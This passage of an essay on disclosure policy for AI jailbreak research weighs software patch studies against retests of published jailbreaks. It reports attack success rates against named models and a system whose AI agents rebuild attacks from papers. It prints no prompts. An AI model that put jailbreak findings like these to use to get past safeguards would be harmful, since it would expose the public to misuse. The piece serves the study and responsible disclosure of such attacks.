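Economists have studied software companies to test the claim that a deadline speeds up repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. Disclosure made a company that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities.

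The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, used these researchers' data on vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long they stayed unpatched. The plot goes against the popular belief that publicity gets vulnerabilities fixed sooner. The two results can both be right. If testers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first, then privately reported flaws will be fixed sooner even though publicity helps. A simple plot can't separate these effects, so the statistical study deserves more weight.

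Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 software flaws that attackers had exploited. When attack code was published before the patch, criminals got a critical head start, and companies showed no greater urgency about fixing the flaw. The sample leaves out any flaws that companies fixed quickly enough to prevent attacks. Still, the analysis suggests that a researcher can get most of the benefit of publicity by announcing a flaw without releasing the attack code.

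The effect is probably weaker for jailbreaks. In the model, an ordinary software patch has an r close to 1 and an e close to 0, while a jailbreak repair may have a much lower r and a much higher e. Pressure can lead a company to prioritize a repair, but that doesn't help if no repair method exists yet.

### What became of published jailbreaks

The best evidence on jailbreaks comes from testing old attacks on new models. Huang and colleagues repeated 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, and success generally fell with each newer generation. Some methods also did far worse than their inventors had reported, so part of the apparent progress since those papers is due to stricter scoring. Some small models resisted only because they couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

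Fang and colleagues found much more variation. Their 30 attacks succeeded an average of 29.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.1, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 94 percent. Two attacks published in late 2023 failed every time. Another, published in October 2024, still succeeded 78 percent of the time, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.1 more than a year later. The average against GPT-OSS-120B was only about 9 percent, yet one attack succeeded 82 percent of the time. Publication evidently gives a company the chance to fix a vulnerability, but the company doesn't always try, or doesn't succeed.

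Retests after a private warning show similarly mixed results. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that the researchers developed in the spring of 2026 and reported to the developers. When they later tried it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it was much less effective but still worked in part. *XOXO* (2025) describes a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant. The researchers told GitHub about it and, after further experiments, believe the company has fixed the specific attack they described.

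None of these studies can show that disclosure caused the improvement, since developers were also learning from other tests. A proper test would compare how quickly companies repaired jailbreaks that researchers published with how quickly they repaired similar ones reported only privately. Companies have the report and repair dates needed for this but don't publish them. On the available evidence, the finding from software probably applies to the particular prompts in a paper, but it is doubtful that it applies to the underlying weakness.

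### Should researchers publish working attacks?

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) says that papers describing attacks were controversial at computer security conferences decades ago but are now routine, because the field came to see that studying failures leads to better designs. Lent and colleagues argue for releasing code as well, because criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while busy defenders may not. They were disappointed to find that 36 percent of the papers in their survey had no usable code. Code also lets other researchers check a result, which matters because the choice of scoring method can change a result from 96 percent to 3 percent.

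*REPRO* (2026) mostly follows this reasoning. The researchers released the program that generates attacks and offered to share the attacks it had found with any affected company that asked. They describe the decision as an ongoing judgment. The policy is generous to other academics but gives companies a weak warning, because a company has to come across the paper before it knows there is anything to request. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* also favored releasing its materials, but its researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, about five months before the paper appeared.

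The case against publishing findings is stronger for chatbots than for most software, because anyone who can copy and paste can use a jailbreak prompt, while using a software exploit often takes some skill.

In the repair model, publishing a working attack raises the chance of misuse from 2 to 10 percent. If the company responds with the broad repair, the chance falls to 1 percent, half of what it was before publication. If the company responds with the narrow filter, the chance is 8 percent, four times what it would have been had the researcher stayed silent. With these figures, publication protects outsiders only if the repair removes more than 80 percent of the risk. A researcher who knows that no good repair exists should therefore be slower to release the attack, even though the lack of a repair makes a waiting period seem pointless.

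A middle course is to publish the results and withhold the method. This raises the company's risk of a scandal much more than the public's risk of an attack. *ADVERSA* (2026) reported results for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but withheld the successful prompts. It gave the companies no warning before publication, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. This was probably harmless, but a warning would have taken little effort and could have been useful, because a company may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that its current product is vulnerable to it.

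AI has made it harder to describe an attack in a paper while keeping the attack itself back. The system built by Fang and colleagues uses AI agents to turn a paper into a working attack in 28 minutes on average. Over all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the originals, and for eight of them the agents had only the text of the paper. Withholding code still makes some difference, but it doesn't prevent a working attack. In a comparison of five attacks, the rebuilt versions succeeded 86.3 percent of the time when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5 percent when they couldn't. A team that wants to withhold an attack now has to leave out the detailed description as well, and then other scientists can't learn much from the paper.

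Researchers should publish everything about an attack on an old research model, or a variation on a well-known technique that yields nothing dangerous, since secrecy would protect almost nobody. If they find a new universal jailbreak on a subject such as biological weapons, they should give the method only to the affected developers and perhaps a trusted government body, and keep it private for as long as close variants still work. They can still publish the names and versions of the products, the test dates, the success rate and how they scored it, when they told each company, and how it responded. Lent and colleagues advise giving 60 to 90 days' notice, which is long enough for a company to add a filter and for the researchers to test it. If the filter fails, they can publish the failure on the announced date without publishing the attack.
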